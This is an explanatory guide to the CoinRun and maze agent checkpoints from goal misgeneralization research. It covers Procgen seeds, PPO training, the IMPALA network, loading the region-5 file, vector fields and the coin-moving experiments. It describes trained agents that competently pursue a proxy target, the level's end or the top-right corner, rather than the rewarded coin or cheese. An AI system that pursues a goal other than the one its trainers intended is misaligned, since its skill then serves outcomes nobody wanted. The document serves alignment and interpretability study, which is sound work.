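# Procgen maze and CoinRun policy checkpoints from goal misgeneralization experiments

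## What are the CoinRun and maze agents, and what do they see and do?

The CoinRun and maze agents are small neural networks that play two simple video games from the pixels on the screen. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained them for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) to show that an agent can learn to play well and still learn the wrong goal. In CoinRun, a platform game, the only reward is a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end of the level. In Maze, the only reward is a piece of cheese, which during training was always in or near the top-right corner. When the researchers put the coin and the cheese in random places, the CoinRun agent mostly kept running to the right-hand end, and the maze agents often went to the top-right corner.

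The saved maze networks have since become a test case for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, found internal activity that tracks the position of the cheese and changed the agent's route by editing that activity.

### Procgen and its seeds

Both games come from Procgen, a suite of 16 game-like environments that OpenAI released in December 2019. The release post, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), raises a concern about older benchmarks, especially the Atari games on which most researchers then tested their agents. An agent that sees nearly the same screens in every run can score well by roughly memorizing a sequence of moves, and researchers can't tell this from its score.

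In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced the Procgen suite, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues trained agents on levels that always came in the same order. The agents became competent at the first several levels in most of the games. When the researchers shuffled the levels, the scores collapsed because the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

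In Procgen, a program builds every level, using a random number generator to choose the layout, obstacles and graphics. The number that starts the generator is the level's seed, and the same seed always gives the same level. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) had already built CoinRun this way in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, and it became the suite's first game. Seeds give researchers an almost endless supply of numbered levels. They can train on one range of seeds and test on another, and anyone else can rebuild the exact level on which an agent did something odd. The software's documentation page, *Procgen Benchmark*, lists two settings, the lowest seed and the number of levels, which together determine the whole set.

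Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues found that agents overfit badly to small training sets, and that in some games they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do as well on new levels as on old ones. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels, so memorizing levels is a poor explanation for how those agents later behaved.

All 16 games have the same interface. At each step the agent receives a 64 × 64 pixel colour image and picks one of 15 actions, each standing for a combination of buttons. Some combinations do nothing in some games.

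### CoinRun

The character starts at the far left of the level. On the way to the coin, it has to avoid stationary saws, enemies that pace back and forth, and chasms, all of which kill it. The only reward is 10 for collecting the coin. An episode, meaning one attempt at one level, ends when the character dies or collects the coin. The 2018 version also ended episodes after 1,000 steps.

By default the image follows the character instead of showing the whole level, so a distant coin can be out of view. The 2018 version painted the character's velocity onto the image. The Procgen version leaves this out, which makes the game significantly harder, according to Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues.

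In the standard CoinRun game, the coin is at the far right end of the level, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues kept it there for training but tested the agent on levels where the coin could be anywhere the character could reach. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same arrangement in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and also got an agent that typically ignored a coin in the middle of the level.

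The designers of Procgen varied nearly everything about a CoinRun level so that agents would have to learn a general skill, but they always put the coin at the same end.

### Maze

The maze agent is a mouse that starts in the bottom-left corner and has to find a single piece of cheese. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The 15 available actions have only five distinct effects: moving up, down, left or right, and staying put.

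The mazes range from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares, with each size equally likely. Each maze is centered on a 25 × 25 grid, and padding fills the rest. Every image shows the network the whole grid, so each square is only about two and a half pixels wide. "The top-right corner" means the corner of the maze, not of the image, and its position in the image changes with the size of the maze. An agent that heads for that corner has therefore learned more than a fixed position on the screen.

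Procgen builds the mazes with Kruskal's algorithm. It starts with every cell walled off, goes through the walls in random order, and removes each one only if the cells on its two sides are not yet connected. The finished maze has no loops, so exactly one direct route joins any two squares. If the cheese is not on the way to the top-right corner, the routes to the cheese and the corner split at one square, which Mini and colleagues call the decision square. The mouse's turn there shows which of the two it is heading toward.

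In the standard Maze game, the cheese can be anywhere. Langosco and colleagues changed the training levels so that the cheese was always in the top-right corner, following an idea Evan Hubinger proposed in 2020. For the test, they placed the cheese at random, as in the standard game.

They also trained a family of maze networks with a looser rule for placing the cheese. Mini and colleagues describe 15 of these, numbered 1 to 15. Network *n* was trained with the cheese on a random free square within the top-right *n* × *n* squares of the maze. The cheese was always in the corner for the region-1 network, but for the region-15 network it could be anywhere in a large part of even the biggest mazes. Most of the interpretability work concerns the region-5 network. On random mazes, it sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, and in a few mazes it reaches neither.

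### How such an agent learns

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step the agent gets an observation (here, one image), takes an action and gets a reward. In these games, the reward is zero until the end.

The agent's policy, or actor, turns the image into a probability for each of the 15 actions, and the program then picks one action at random according to those probabilities. The same agent may therefore take different routes through the same maze on different runs, so careful studies examine the probabilities as well as the route.

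The value function, or critic, takes the same image and outputs a single number, an estimate of the reward still to come. Langosco and colleagues discount later reward by a factor of 0.999 per step, so a coin worth 10 that is 100 steps away counts for 10 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9. The critic doesn't choose actions. Its estimates serve as a baseline during training, and the finished agent can run without it.

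The training algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The current policy plays for a while, and PPO compares the results after each action with the critic's estimate. PPO then adjusts the network to make an action more likely in that situation if the results were better than estimated, and less likely if they were worse. It limits the size of each adjustment so that one lucky or unlucky batch of games cannot change the policy much. PPO also uses these games to train the critic, moving its estimates towards the rewards the agent received.

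PPO adjusts the policy based only on which actions came before a reward of 10. The coin is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, so a policy that heads for coins and one that heads right collect the same rewards. Training produces whichever one this kind of network learns more easily.

### What the network is made of

The actor and the critic share a convolutional network and differ only in their last layers. A convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across the image, and each filter computes one number, called an activation, at every position. The grid of activations from one filter is called a channel. The grid keeps the layout of the image, so a high activation in the upper left of a channel is a response to something in the upper left of the maze. Comparing a picture of a channel with the maze often shows at once what the channel responds to. Mini and colleagues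 identified by eye the channels that track the cheese, then tested them by experiment.

The network also has residual connections, which add the input of a group of layers to its output. The layers then only need to compute a change to that input, and information from early in the network, such as where the cheese is, can reach later layers more or less intact.

Activations differ from image to image. The weights, the numbers inside the filters and other layers, change during training and then stay fixed. A checkpoint is a file of those weights. Anyone with the file and the network's code can run the trained agent without repeating the training, which took Langosco and colleagues about 30 hours per agent on a graphics processor.

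### Goal misgeneralization and failures of capability

Imagine two agents playing a CoinRun test level with a pit a third of the way along, the coin on a platform halfway, and the usual wall at the right-hand end. One agent runs into the pit and dies. The other jumps the pit, dodges the saws, runs past the coin and reaches the wall. Both score zero, but for different reasons. The first agent lacked the skill for the level, which is a failure of capability. The second had the skill to take the coin but used it to reach the wall instead. This second failure is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in conditions unlike those of its training but pursues something other than what its trainers rewarded.

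Langosco and colleagues broadly count it as a capability failure when a CoinRun agent dies or gets stuck and so reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level. They count it as goal misgeneralization when the agent misses the coin but reaches the end. In the slides for their conference talk, they also cause a capability failure deliberately, by changing the image's contrast so that the agent can no longer cope with the level at all.

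They care about the distinction because the two failures could have different consequences in a more powerful system. Incompetence causes accidents, while a competent agent with the wrong goal can use its skill to reach states that nobody wanted, and its failures are not random. Failures in these two games don't have such serious consequences.

Goal misgeneralization also differs from a badly chosen reward. If designers reward the wrong thing, the agent scores highly while behaving in a way they dislike. The CoinRun agent was trained with a sound reward, 10 for getting the coin, but it scores poorly by that same reward.

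Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. The training levels must vary enough for the agent to learn skills that still work when conditions change; otherwise it just fails. There must also be a proxy, another target that coincides with the reward in training but not afterwards. Procgen provides the variety, and the fixed position of the coin or the cheese provides the proxy. Even when both conditions hold, an agent could still happen to learn the intended goal.

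The proxy can also be a colour rather than a place. In another of their maze experiments, the reward was a yellow diagonal line that appeared at random spots. At test time the maze held a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding cases where it had to cross the line to reach the gem. It had generalized by colour rather than shape. This case is less clear-cut than CoinRun because rewarding a yellow line doesn't show whether the trainers meant the colour or the shape, so Langosco and colleagues call it misgeneralization only *if* the agent was supposed to collect lines.

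An early version of their paper used the term "objective robustness failure", which still appears in older discussions. They took "goal misgeneralization" from Shah and colleagues. The formal definition uses a framework that Laurent Orseau and colleagues proposed in 2018. A policy misgeneralizes its goal when its test reward is low and the paths τ it takes are, on average, more probable under a mixture of goal-directed "agents" than under a mixture of unoptimized "devices" (*p*<sub>agt</sub>(τ) > *p*<sub>dev</sub>(τ)).

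"Goal" here describes behaviour. Saying that the CoinRun agent has the goal of moving right means that it behaves as if it were trying to move right. More than one such description can fit the same runs. Langosco and colleagues point out that "head for a tall, left-facing wall" would fit most of them just as well.

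## Who trained the agents, and how is the network built?

### From a forum post to a conference paper

Langosco and colleagues took the idea for their maze experiment from a 2020 forum post by AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, *Towards an empirical investigation of inner alignment*. "Inner alignment" is the usual name for the problem of getting a system to pursue the objective its designers trained it on. In 2019, Hubinger and four co-authors were perhaps among the first to distinguish goal misgeneralization explicitly from failures of capability. Langosco and colleagues took another of their games, in which the agent collects keys to open chests, from a 2019 post by Matthew Barnett.

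Jack Koch and Lauro Langosco had independently proposed demonstrating goal misgeneralization in a working agent. The AI Safety Camp, a programme that brings people together for research projects, connected them with Lee Sharkey and Jacob Pfau. Sharkey suggested using Procgen and devised the CoinRun experiment. All four set up and trained the CoinRun agent, while Langosco and Pfau modified the games. In 2021 they and a fifth collaborator, James Le, released a preprint that used the problem's old name, "objective robustness failure", which builds on a term of Hubinger's.

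David Krueger joined after the preprint. He proposed the formal definition in terms of agents and devices, as well as the experiment that varies the size of the region where the cheese can appear. Langosco ran the training for that experiment. The region-5 network therefore comes from this second phase of the project, and its experiment had a different purpose, which was to find out how much the cheese's position must vary before an agent learns to go to the cheese.

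The paper, by Langosco and colleagues, appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2022. The official record lists five authors. Later copies list six, because Laurent Orseau, who ran the gridworld experiment that tests the formal definition, joined after the conference's deadline for adding authors. The conference also lists the first author as "Langosco Di Langosco", so citations under "Langosco" or "Di Langosco", dated 2021, 2022 or 2023, can all refer to versions of the same work.

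### The training recipe

Langosco and colleagues used an ordinary training method, which matters for the paper's argument because an unusual algorithm would have been an easy explanation for the agents' odd behaviour. They based their code on *train procgen pytorch*, which H. Lee published in 2020 to reproduce the original Procgen paper's results in PyTorch, a standard neural network library. Lee tried to match OpenAI's implementation as closely as possible, including the random distribution used to set the convolutional layers' starting weights.

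Langosco and colleagues trained each agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, an average of 2,000 steps per level. They used Procgen's "hard" mode, the more difficult of the two settings for which Lee gives commands. Each run took 30 hours on an Nvidia V100 graphics processor, or roughly 1,850 steps per second. Lee's example for testing generalization in hard mode also runs for 200 million steps, but it uses 500 levels.

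Langosco and colleagues list four workers, each running 64 copies of the game. The agent plays 256 steps in every copy before its weights change, so one round of play yields 4 × 64 × 256 = 65,536 steps. PPO then goes through these steps three times, in eight batches each time, and updates the weights after every batch. By this count, a full run has about 3,050 rounds and 73,000 weight updates.

Their list gives a batch size of 2,048, but an eighth of 65,536 is 8,192. Lee's code probably accounts for the difference, because it can split a large batch to fit into the graphics processor's memory, in this case into four pieces of 2,048, and add up the results before it changes the weights.

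Several other settings shape what the agent learns:

- **Discount, γ = 0.999.** At this rate ten wasted steps cost the agent only about 1% of the reward, so it has little reason to hurry.
- **Learning rate, 0.0005.** This sets the size of each change to the weights. The optimizer, Adam, adjusts the step separately for every weight.
- **Entropy bonus, 0.01.** Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the 15 actions. PPO adds a small reward for higher entropy, which discourages the agent from settling on one action before it has tried the others.
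- **Clip range, 0.2.** This sets PPO's limit on each adjustment, in the way the formula below shows.
- **Reward normalization.** The software rescales the rewards before PPO uses them. The critic learns in those rescaled units, so anyone who reads its output should not expect a value near 10 beside the cheese.

The clip range does the work that gives PPO its name. Let *r* be the new probability of an action divided by its probability when the agent took it, and let *A* be the advantage, meaning how much better things went than the critic expected. PPO maximizes the average of

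min(*r* · *A*, clip(*r*, 0.8, 1.2) · *A*).

If the agent turned right with probability 0.50 and things went better than expected, raising that probability increases the objective only until the probability reaches 0.60. If things went worse than expected, lowering the probability increases the objective only until it reaches 0.40. The tutorial *Proximal Policy Optimization* explains that simpler methods make one change per sample of play, because repeated changes on the same sample carry the policy too far from the one that produced the sample. Limiting the gain in this way, called clipping, lets PPO use each sample several times.

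How PPO computes the advantage depends on one more setting, λ = 0.95. At each step *t*, the software works out how far the critic's estimate *V* was off:

δₜ = reward + γ*V*(next image) − *V*(current image).

The advantage of the action at step *t* is then the sum δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …, continued as far as the recorded play allows. With these settings γλ is about 0.949, so a surprise 13 steps later counts for about half as much as an immediate one, and a surprise 100 steps later counts for about half a percent as much. In a long maze, reaching the cheese therefore has almost no direct effect on the advantages of the mouse's first moves. The first moves get credit through the critic, once it has learned to assign higher values to positions from which the agent usually reaches the cheese.

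The agents have no memory. Langosco and colleagues left out the original network's recurrent part, which carries information from one step to the next. They also didn't use frame stacking, which feeds the network several recent images at once. This doesn't matter in Maze, but in CoinRun a single image of a character in mid-air doesn't show whether it is rising or falling.

### One image's path through the network

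Lasse Espeholt and colleagues designed the network in 2018 for IMPALA, a system for training agents across many machines. The maze and CoinRun agents use this network but were trained with PPO instead of IMPALA's training method. Mini and colleagues note that the architecture is the same for every game, which is why the maze agents have outputs for buttons that do nothing in a maze.

The input is a 64 × 64 pixel image with three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue. It passes through three IMPALA blocks of the same design. Each block starts with a convolution with 3 × 3 filters. Max pooling then takes the largest value in each 3 × 3 window, moving the window two positions at a time, which halves the height and width of the grid. Two residual blocks follow. Each applies a ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero), a convolution, another ReLU and another convolution, then adds the result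 to its input. Each IMPALA block therefore has five convolutions, giving the total of 15 that Mini and colleagues report.

The table shows how the network processes one image. The third column gives the width, in pixels, of the square region of the image that can affect one activation, and the fourth gives the number of weights. Both columns, and the figure of 64 channels in the first block, are based on calculations explained below.

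| Step | Output (channels × height × width) | Pixels across | Weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Image | 3 × 64 × 64 | 1 | – |
| Block 1: convolution | 64 × 64 × 64 | 3 | 1,792 |
| Block 1: pooling | 64 × 32 × 32 | 5 | 0 |
| Block 1: both residual blocks | 64 × 32 × 32 | 21 | 147,712 |
| Block 2: convolution | 128 × 32 × 32 | 25 | 73,856 |
| Block 2: pooling | 128 × 16 × 16 | 29 | 0 |
| **Block 2: first residual block (steering layer)** | **128 × 16 × 16** | **45** | **295,168** |
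| Block 2: second residual block | 128 × 16 × 16 | 61 | 295,168 |
| Block 3: convolution | 128 × 16 × 16 | 69 | 147,584 |
| Block 3: pooling | 128 × 8 × 8 | 77 | 0 |
| Block 3: both residual blocks | 128 × 8 × 8 | 141 | 590,336 |
| Flattening and linear layer | 256 | whole image | 2,097,408 |
| Policy head | 15 | whole image | 3,855 |
| Value head | 1 | whole image | 257 |
| **Total** | | | **3,653,136** |

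The row in bold is the layer where Mini and colleagues found the cheese-tracking channels and made most of their edits. It comes after eight of the 15 convolutions and has 128 × 16 × 16 = 32,768 activations. It is the output of the addition (`resadd`) in the first residual block of the second IMPALA block, and is named `embedder.block2.res1.resadd_out` in their code. An edit there passes through the second IMPALA block's other residual block and the whole third IMPALA block before it affects the agent's action.

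After the third block, the network applies a ReLU and flattens the 128 grids of 8 × 8 into one list of 8,192 numbers. A linear layer turns this list into 256 numbers, each a weighted sum of all 8,192, and another ReLU follows. The policy head and the value head both take these 256 numbers as input, so training the value head also changes the layers that the policy head depends on.

The policy head gives each of the 15 actions a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Mini and colleagues add up the probabilities of actions that have the same effect in a maze. Three actions move the mouse left, three move it right, one moves it up, one moves it down, and the other seven leave it where it is. A network that gave all 15 actions equal probability would leave the mouse in place 47% of the time and move it right three times as often as up. Training has to overcome that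 imbalance before the mouse can reach the top of a maze efficiently.

### Counting the weights

Mini and colleagues report that the network has 3.5 million parameters (weights and biases). Counting them layer by layer gives a slightly higher total. A 3 × 3 convolution with *a* input channels and *b* output channels has 9*ab* weights and *b* biases, which are constants added to the layer's results. The first convolution has 9 × 3 × 64 + 64 = 1,792 parameters, and a convolution from 128 channels to 128 has 147,584. The linear layer has 8,192 × 256 + 256 = 2,097,408, which is 57% of the network's parameters.

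The network's parameter count depends on the number of channels in each block. Mini and colleagues give that number only for the second block, which has 128. The other two can be inferred from public code for the same design, duo-ai's *Source code for duo_ai.models.impala*, which starts with 16, 32 and 32 channels and multiplies all three by a common scale factor. The second block has 128 channels only if that factor is four, so the first has 64 and the third has 128. This gives the network 3,653,136 parameters.

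The counting method is sound, since it gives 626,256 parameters for the standard network with 16, 32 and 32 channels, exactly the number in *Impoola* (2025), a paper on enlarging this type of network. The gap between the calculated 3.65 million and the published 3.5 million may be loose rounding, but a first block with 32 channels instead of 64 would give 3,504,656, which fits the published figure better. The 64-channel width is inferred from the usual design, and loading a checkpoint would confirm or correct it. The steering layer has the same shape either way.

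The number of weights is also a poor guide to how many of them matter. *Impoola* reports that after PPO training on Procgen, many units in the linear layer were dormant, with outputs close to zero. If the maze networks are similar, much of their largest layer may have little effect on what the mouse does.

### How much of the image reaches one activation

An activation in a convolutional layer depends only on a patch of the image, called its receptive field. The size of this patch matters for interpreting the steering layer because it limits how much of the image can affect each activation.

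The calculation follows the layers in order. A 3 × 3 filter or pooling window reads one neighbour on each side, so it widens the patch by twice the distance between neighbouring positions, measured in pixels of the original image. That distance starts at 1 and doubles with every pooling step:

1. The first convolution widens the patch from 1 pixel to 3, and pooling widens it to 5. Neighbouring positions are now 2 pixels apart.
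2. The four convolutions in the first block's residual blocks add 4 pixels each, which makes 21.
3. The second block's first convolution adds 4, for 25, and its pooling adds another 4, for 29. Neighbouring positions are now 4 pixels apart.
4. The two convolutions in the next residual block add 8 each. The total is 45.

This assumes that pooling comes before the residual blocks, as in duo-ai's version of the design. The number of channels does not affect it.

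A 45 × 45 pixel patch of the 64 × 64 image covers about 17 maze squares in each direction, so one activation near the middle of the steering layer can depend on the whole of a small or medium-sized maze. But in a maze of 25 × 25 squares, no activation at this layer can depend on both a mouse in the bottom-left corner and cheese in the top-right corner, so the network can relate the two only in later layers. By the end of the third block, the patch would be 141 pixels wide, so every activation there can depend on the entire image.

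By the same arithmetic, a pixel in the top-left corner of the image can change only 6 × 6 of the 16 × 16 positions in each channel of the steering layer, and a pixel in the middle can change 11 × 11. Mini and colleagues use this limit to interpret their experiments. They reason that activations far from the cheese mostly carry information about their own part of the maze, because each convolution passes information only a short distance.

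These figures are upper limits. They include every pixel that can affect an activation, but a pixel near the edge of the patch may have very little influence in practice.

### How the network can know where "top right" is

A convolutional layer can use the edges of the image to distinguish the top-right corner from other places, even though a filter that responds to cheese responds in the same way everywhere in the image.

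A 3 × 3 filter centred on an edge pixel extends past the edge of the image. The software fills the missing positions with zeros, which is called zero-padding and keeps the output the same size as the input. Zero-padding can reveal where the borders are, even in a uniform image. For example, if every pixel and all nine filter weights are 1, the output is 9 in the interior, 6 along an edge, where three of the nine inputs are padding, and 4 in a corner, where five are padding.

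Other filters can distinguish between the borders. A filter with weights only in its top row gives zero along the top edge of this image and a positive number everywhere else. A filter with weights only in its right column does the same for the right edge. A later layer can combine the two into a channel that is active only in the top-right corner. Each further convolution can spread this information further into the grid.

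Each activation at the steering layer can depend on a patch of the image that extends 22 pixels in every direction from its centre. This patch crosses an edge of the image for all but the middle 5 × 5 of the 256 positions in each channel. Activations at the other 231 positions can therefore carry some information about their location, even if the image itself gives no clue.

Flattening adds a more direct source of position information. The linear layer has separate weights for each of the 8 × 8 positions in each channel, so it can treat activity in the top right differently from the same activity in the bottom left. But flattening happens at the end of the network, after the steering layer, so if an activation at the steering layer depends on absolute position, the information must come from the padding or from something visible in the image.

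The maze agents need more than position in the image, because the corner of the maze is the corner of the image only in the largest mazes. In smaller mazes, the network has to find the corner from the visible pattern of corridors. In CoinRun, the view moves with the character, so the network can use zero-padding to tell where something is on the screen but not how far along the level it is. The architecture can represent policies such as "go to the top-right corner", but this doesn't explain why training produced them, and the explanation differs somewhat between the coin and the cheese.

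## Which checkpoints were released, and how are they run?

The maze and CoinRun agents have the same architecture and differ only in their weights. Most of the interpretability work uses one file, `model_rand_region_5.pth`, which contains the weights of the region-5 maze network. Mini and colleagues published their analysis code as procgen-tools, and its documentation links to a Google Drive folder of weights.

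The exact checkpoint file matters more for interpretability than for studies of behaviour. Training starts from random weights, so a second region-5 network might behave much like the first but track the cheese in different channels. Mini and colleagues report that channel 55 tracks the cheese, but that channel number applies only to the network they studied.

### What is public

| Agents | Training levels | What is public |
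|---|---|---|
| Maze, region-5 | Cheese within the top-right 5 × 5 squares | Code and weights |
| Maze, the other 14 region-*n* networks | Cheese within the top-right *n* × *n* squares | Code; Mini and colleagues had the weights, but a complete public set is unconfirmed |
| CoinRun, standard | Coin always at the right-hand end | Code; public weights unconfirmed |
| CoinRun, mixed | Coin placed at random in 2% or more of levels | Code; public weights unconfirmed |
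| Maze II | A yellow diagonal line at a random spot | Code; public weights unconfirmed |
| Keys and chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Code; public weights unconfirmed |

Langosco and colleagues' paper links to the modified games, the training code and videos of the agents, but doesn't mention weights. This is only weak evidence that the other weights are private, because the paper doesn't mention the maze networks' weights either, and Mini and colleagues clearly obtained those without training any of the 15 networks themselves.

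Anyone who needs one of the unconfirmed agents can train a replacement with the public code, but its weights and behaviour may differ from the original's.

A row of the table can also stand for several files. Langosco and colleagues say the misgeneralization was consistent across multiple random seeds for training. These seeds set the randomness of a training run, not the layout of a level, so each experiment must have produced more than one network. The two papers also differ on the number of maze networks. Langosco and colleagues plot results for region sizes from 1 to 16, while Mini and colleagues count 15 networks and don't mention one for region size 16.

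### The three code bases

**procgenAISC** (the suffix stands for AI Safety Camp) contains the modified games. OpenAI wrote Procgen in C++, so moving the cheese to a fixed corner means changing the game's source code and rebuilding it. Training a new region-*n* network requires this code, but OpenAI's standard Maze game is enough to test an existing one on cheese in random places.

**train-procgen-pytorch** contains the PPO training code. It has the same name as the H. Lee repository it builds on, so the two are easy to confuse. Langosco and colleagues cite the version under the GitHub account `jbkjr` for their own agents.

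**procgen-tools** runs trained agents on chosen mazes, plots their behaviour, and records or changes their activations. Mini and colleagues cite the original repository, which is under Ulisse Mini's account, `UlisseMini`. It has at least seven forks, which are copies that other people can change independently. A fork may help locate a missing file, but the original is safer to start with, partly because a PyTorch weights file can contain code that runs when someone opens it.

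The procgen-tools Python package does not include the weights. The download on PyPI's *procgen-tools* page is 18.4 kB, too small to hold 3.5 million weights, which take up about 14 MB at the usual four bytes each.

### Loading the region-5 network and running it on a seed

These steps run the network on seed 0 of the standard Maze game. The procgen-tools code handles most of them, but knowing what each one does helps with debugging.

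1. **Get the code and the weights.** Clone the original procgen-tools repository and download `model_rand_region_5.pth` from the folder linked in its documentation.
2. **Build an empty network.** The code first has to create an IMPALA network with three input colours and 15 actions, whose weights are random at this point.
3. **Copy in the weights.** PyTorch's `torch.load` reads the file, and `load_state_dict` copies each array of numbers into the layer with the same name. By default it raises an error if a name or a shape doesn't match. The shape of the first convolution's weights also shows whether the first block has 32 or 64 channels.
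4. **Create the maze.** Set `start_level=0` and `num_levels=1`, so that the game can only produce seed 0. Set `distribution_mode="hard"`, the mode in which Langosco and colleagues trained their agents.
5. **Prepare the image.** Procgen supplies the image as 64 × 64 × 3 numbers from 0 to 255. PyTorch's convolutions need the colours first, as 3 × 64 × 64, and the numbers must be on the same scale as in training. The usual convention is to divide them by 255.
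6. **Choose an action.** The program runs the network on the image, draws one action at random from the policy's probabilities and passes it to the game.
7. **Repeat.** The game returns a new image, and steps 5 and 6 run again until the episode ends.

Some training programs also rescale each image using running averages of earlier images, so anyone running the agent later needs those averages as well as the weights. Lee's notes on *train procgen pytorch* advise against this normalization in Procgen, and leaving it out removes one possible source of error.

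On seed 0, the mouse tends to stop well below the top-right corner even with the unmodified region-5 network, so an odd stopping place is not proof of a loading error.

The version of the game that produced a maze is also worth recording. A modified game may use its random numbers in a different order from the standard game, so the same seed could give a different layout.

### Why the loader needs 15 actions

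The loader's number of actions has to be set to 15 to match the saved weights, because the policy head has one set of 256 weights for each of Procgen's 15 actions. Mini and colleagues list only the five distinct maze actions in their paper, but a network built with five actions has only five sets of weights, so the file fails to load.

The analysis code can group the 15 actions into five, but only after softmax, because adding scores instead of probabilities can give the wrong answer.

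For example, suppose the three actions that move the mouse right each have a score of 0, and the one that moves it up has a score of 1. Softmax gives each action a weight of *e* raised to its score. Each right action gets 1, for a total of 3, and up gets about 2.72. The single most likely action is up, but the mouse is more likely to move right, so the highest score alone doesn't show which way the mouse will probably move.

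### Vector fields

A recording of one run shows only the squares that the mouse happened to visit and the actions that the program happened to draw. To get a fuller picture, Mini proposed a plot called a vector field. The software places the mouse on every free square of the maze in turn, runs the network once for each position, and draws an arrow there. The arrow's horizontal and vertical parts are

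*x* = P(right) − P(left) and *y* = P(up) − P(down).

If the probabilities on a square are 0.62 for right, 0.08 for left, 0.20 for up, 0.04 for down and 0.06 for staying put, the arrow is (0.54, 0.16). It is long and points mostly to the right.

A plot of the largest maze, which is 25 × 25, takes 337 runs of the network, one for each square the mouse can stand on. Those squares are the 13 × 13 = 169 cells and the 168 openings in the walls that join them all without loops.

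The method suits this agent because the network has no memory and the walls and cheese don't move. The mouse's behavior on a square therefore hardly depends on how it got there, so one plot covers nearly everything the agent might do in that maze. No single plot could cover the CoinRun agent's behavior in a level this way, because the enemies and the view move.

The arrows leave out some information, because five probabilities that add up to 1 contain four independent numbers and an arrow shows only two. A mouse that goes left half the time and right half the time gets an arrow of length zero, and so does a mouse that always stays put. When an arrow is very short, the probabilities show which kind of behavior produced it.

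Mini and colleagues also use vector fields to show how editing the network changes the policy. They plot the arrows before the edit, the arrows after it, and the difference between the two, which shows where in the maze the policy changed.

Their pictures usually leave out the padding around smaller mazes, but the network always receives the padded image. A square near the top of a picture may therefore be near the middle of the network's input, so positions in the picture may not line up with positions in a grid of activations.

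### The maze editor

Two seeds usually give mazes that differ in their walls and in the position of the cheese, so comparing them can't show which difference changed the agent's behaviour. Mini's maze editor lets researchers change one thing while keeping the rest of the maze the same. In their experiments, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, moved it to each square in turn, or opened a path to a higher point at the top right.

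Edited mazes can also be unlike anything in the agent's training. Every training level had cheese, so a maze without cheese is new to the network even if its walls resemble those in training. Editing the walls can create a loop, which may allow more than one direct route to the cheese, whereas the idea of a decision square assumes there is only one.

### The region-1 and region-5 networks

The best-known maze experiment from Langosco and colleagues uses the fixed-corner agent, which Mini and colleagues call region-1, while the interpretability work uses the region-5 network. The two are easy to confuse because short summaries often describe either one as trained with the cheese "in the top-right corner".

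The difference changes what the agent had to learn. For region-1, going to the corner always earned the full reward, so the agent never needed to notice the cheese. For region-5, an agent that went to the corner and stopped would usually have missed the cheese, which was equally likely to be on any free square in the top-right 5 × 5 region. In any maze of 5 × 5 squares or more, that region contains at least nine free squares, because Procgen puts a cell on every second square in each direction. The cheese was therefore in the corner in at most one level in nine.

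The region-5 rule hardly restricted the cheese in the smallest mazes, because a 5 × 5 region covers all of a 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 maze. These are two of the 12 maze sizes Procgen uses, which are all odd and equally common, so the cheese could be almost anywhere in about one in six training levels.

Mini and colleagues found that the region-5 network often pursues cheese outside the top-right 5 × 5 squares, whereas the region-1 and region-2 networks did not. The cheese-tracking channels in region-5 are not evidence that the fixed-corner agent also tracked the cheese, nor can we assume that region-5 ignores the cheese because the fixed-corner agent did.

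The file name is the simplest way to tell which network someone used, since the number after `rand_region` gives the size of the region, not the maze. Ulisse Mini also trained a new network with the same 5 × 5 rule to check how its reward rose during training, so "a region-5 network" may not be the one in the published analysis.

### Licences and upkeep

Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, lists both *procgen-tools* and OpenAI's original Procgen under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and share the code with few conditions. Neither Langosco and colleagues nor Mini and colleagues state a licence for the weights in their papers, and a code licence does not automatically cover files in a separate Google Drive folder, so anyone who wants to republish the weights should ask first.

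OpenAI still maintains Procgen, but only with bug fixes and minor updates, according to the *Procgen Benchmark* package page. The Ecosyste.ms directory lists a code change in March 2026 and 19 open issues for Procgen. It lists two open issues for procgen-tools, whose only PyPI release is version 0.1.

The procgen-tools repository has 31 dependencies and includes a Dockerfile, a recipe for building a ready-made software environment. The Dockerfile uses the latest version of PyTorch rather than a fixed one, so someone who builds it today will get a newer version than Mini and colleagues had in 2023, and code that worked then may fail. Neither PyPI's procgen-tools page nor the directory entry describes a specific installation failure. Once an installation works, it is worth recording the version of every package in it.

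## What did the CoinRun agent learn instead of seeking the coin?

The CoinRun agent learned to avoid hazards and keep moving right. Its critic's value estimates are highest when the character is next to the wall at the end of the level. The coin has little effect on the agent's behavior or the critic's estimates. The evidence comes from experiments that moved the coin, made it invisible, or let the character walk through the end wall.

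### Moving the coin

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of what became the goal misgeneralization paper, describes the main test. The agent played levels it had never seen, with the coin at a random reachable spot. It sometimes ran into the coin by accident but often missed it and continued to the far end.

The character crosses the level from left to right, so a randomly placed coin is often in its way. Touching the coin earns the full reward whether or not the agent was heading for it, which complicates the scoring.

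Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) show in *CoinRun* how often an agent can get the coin by accident. They trained their own agent on the same number of levels and steps as the original, then tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that takes no visual input and switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving right while pressing down got the coin 55.50% of the time.

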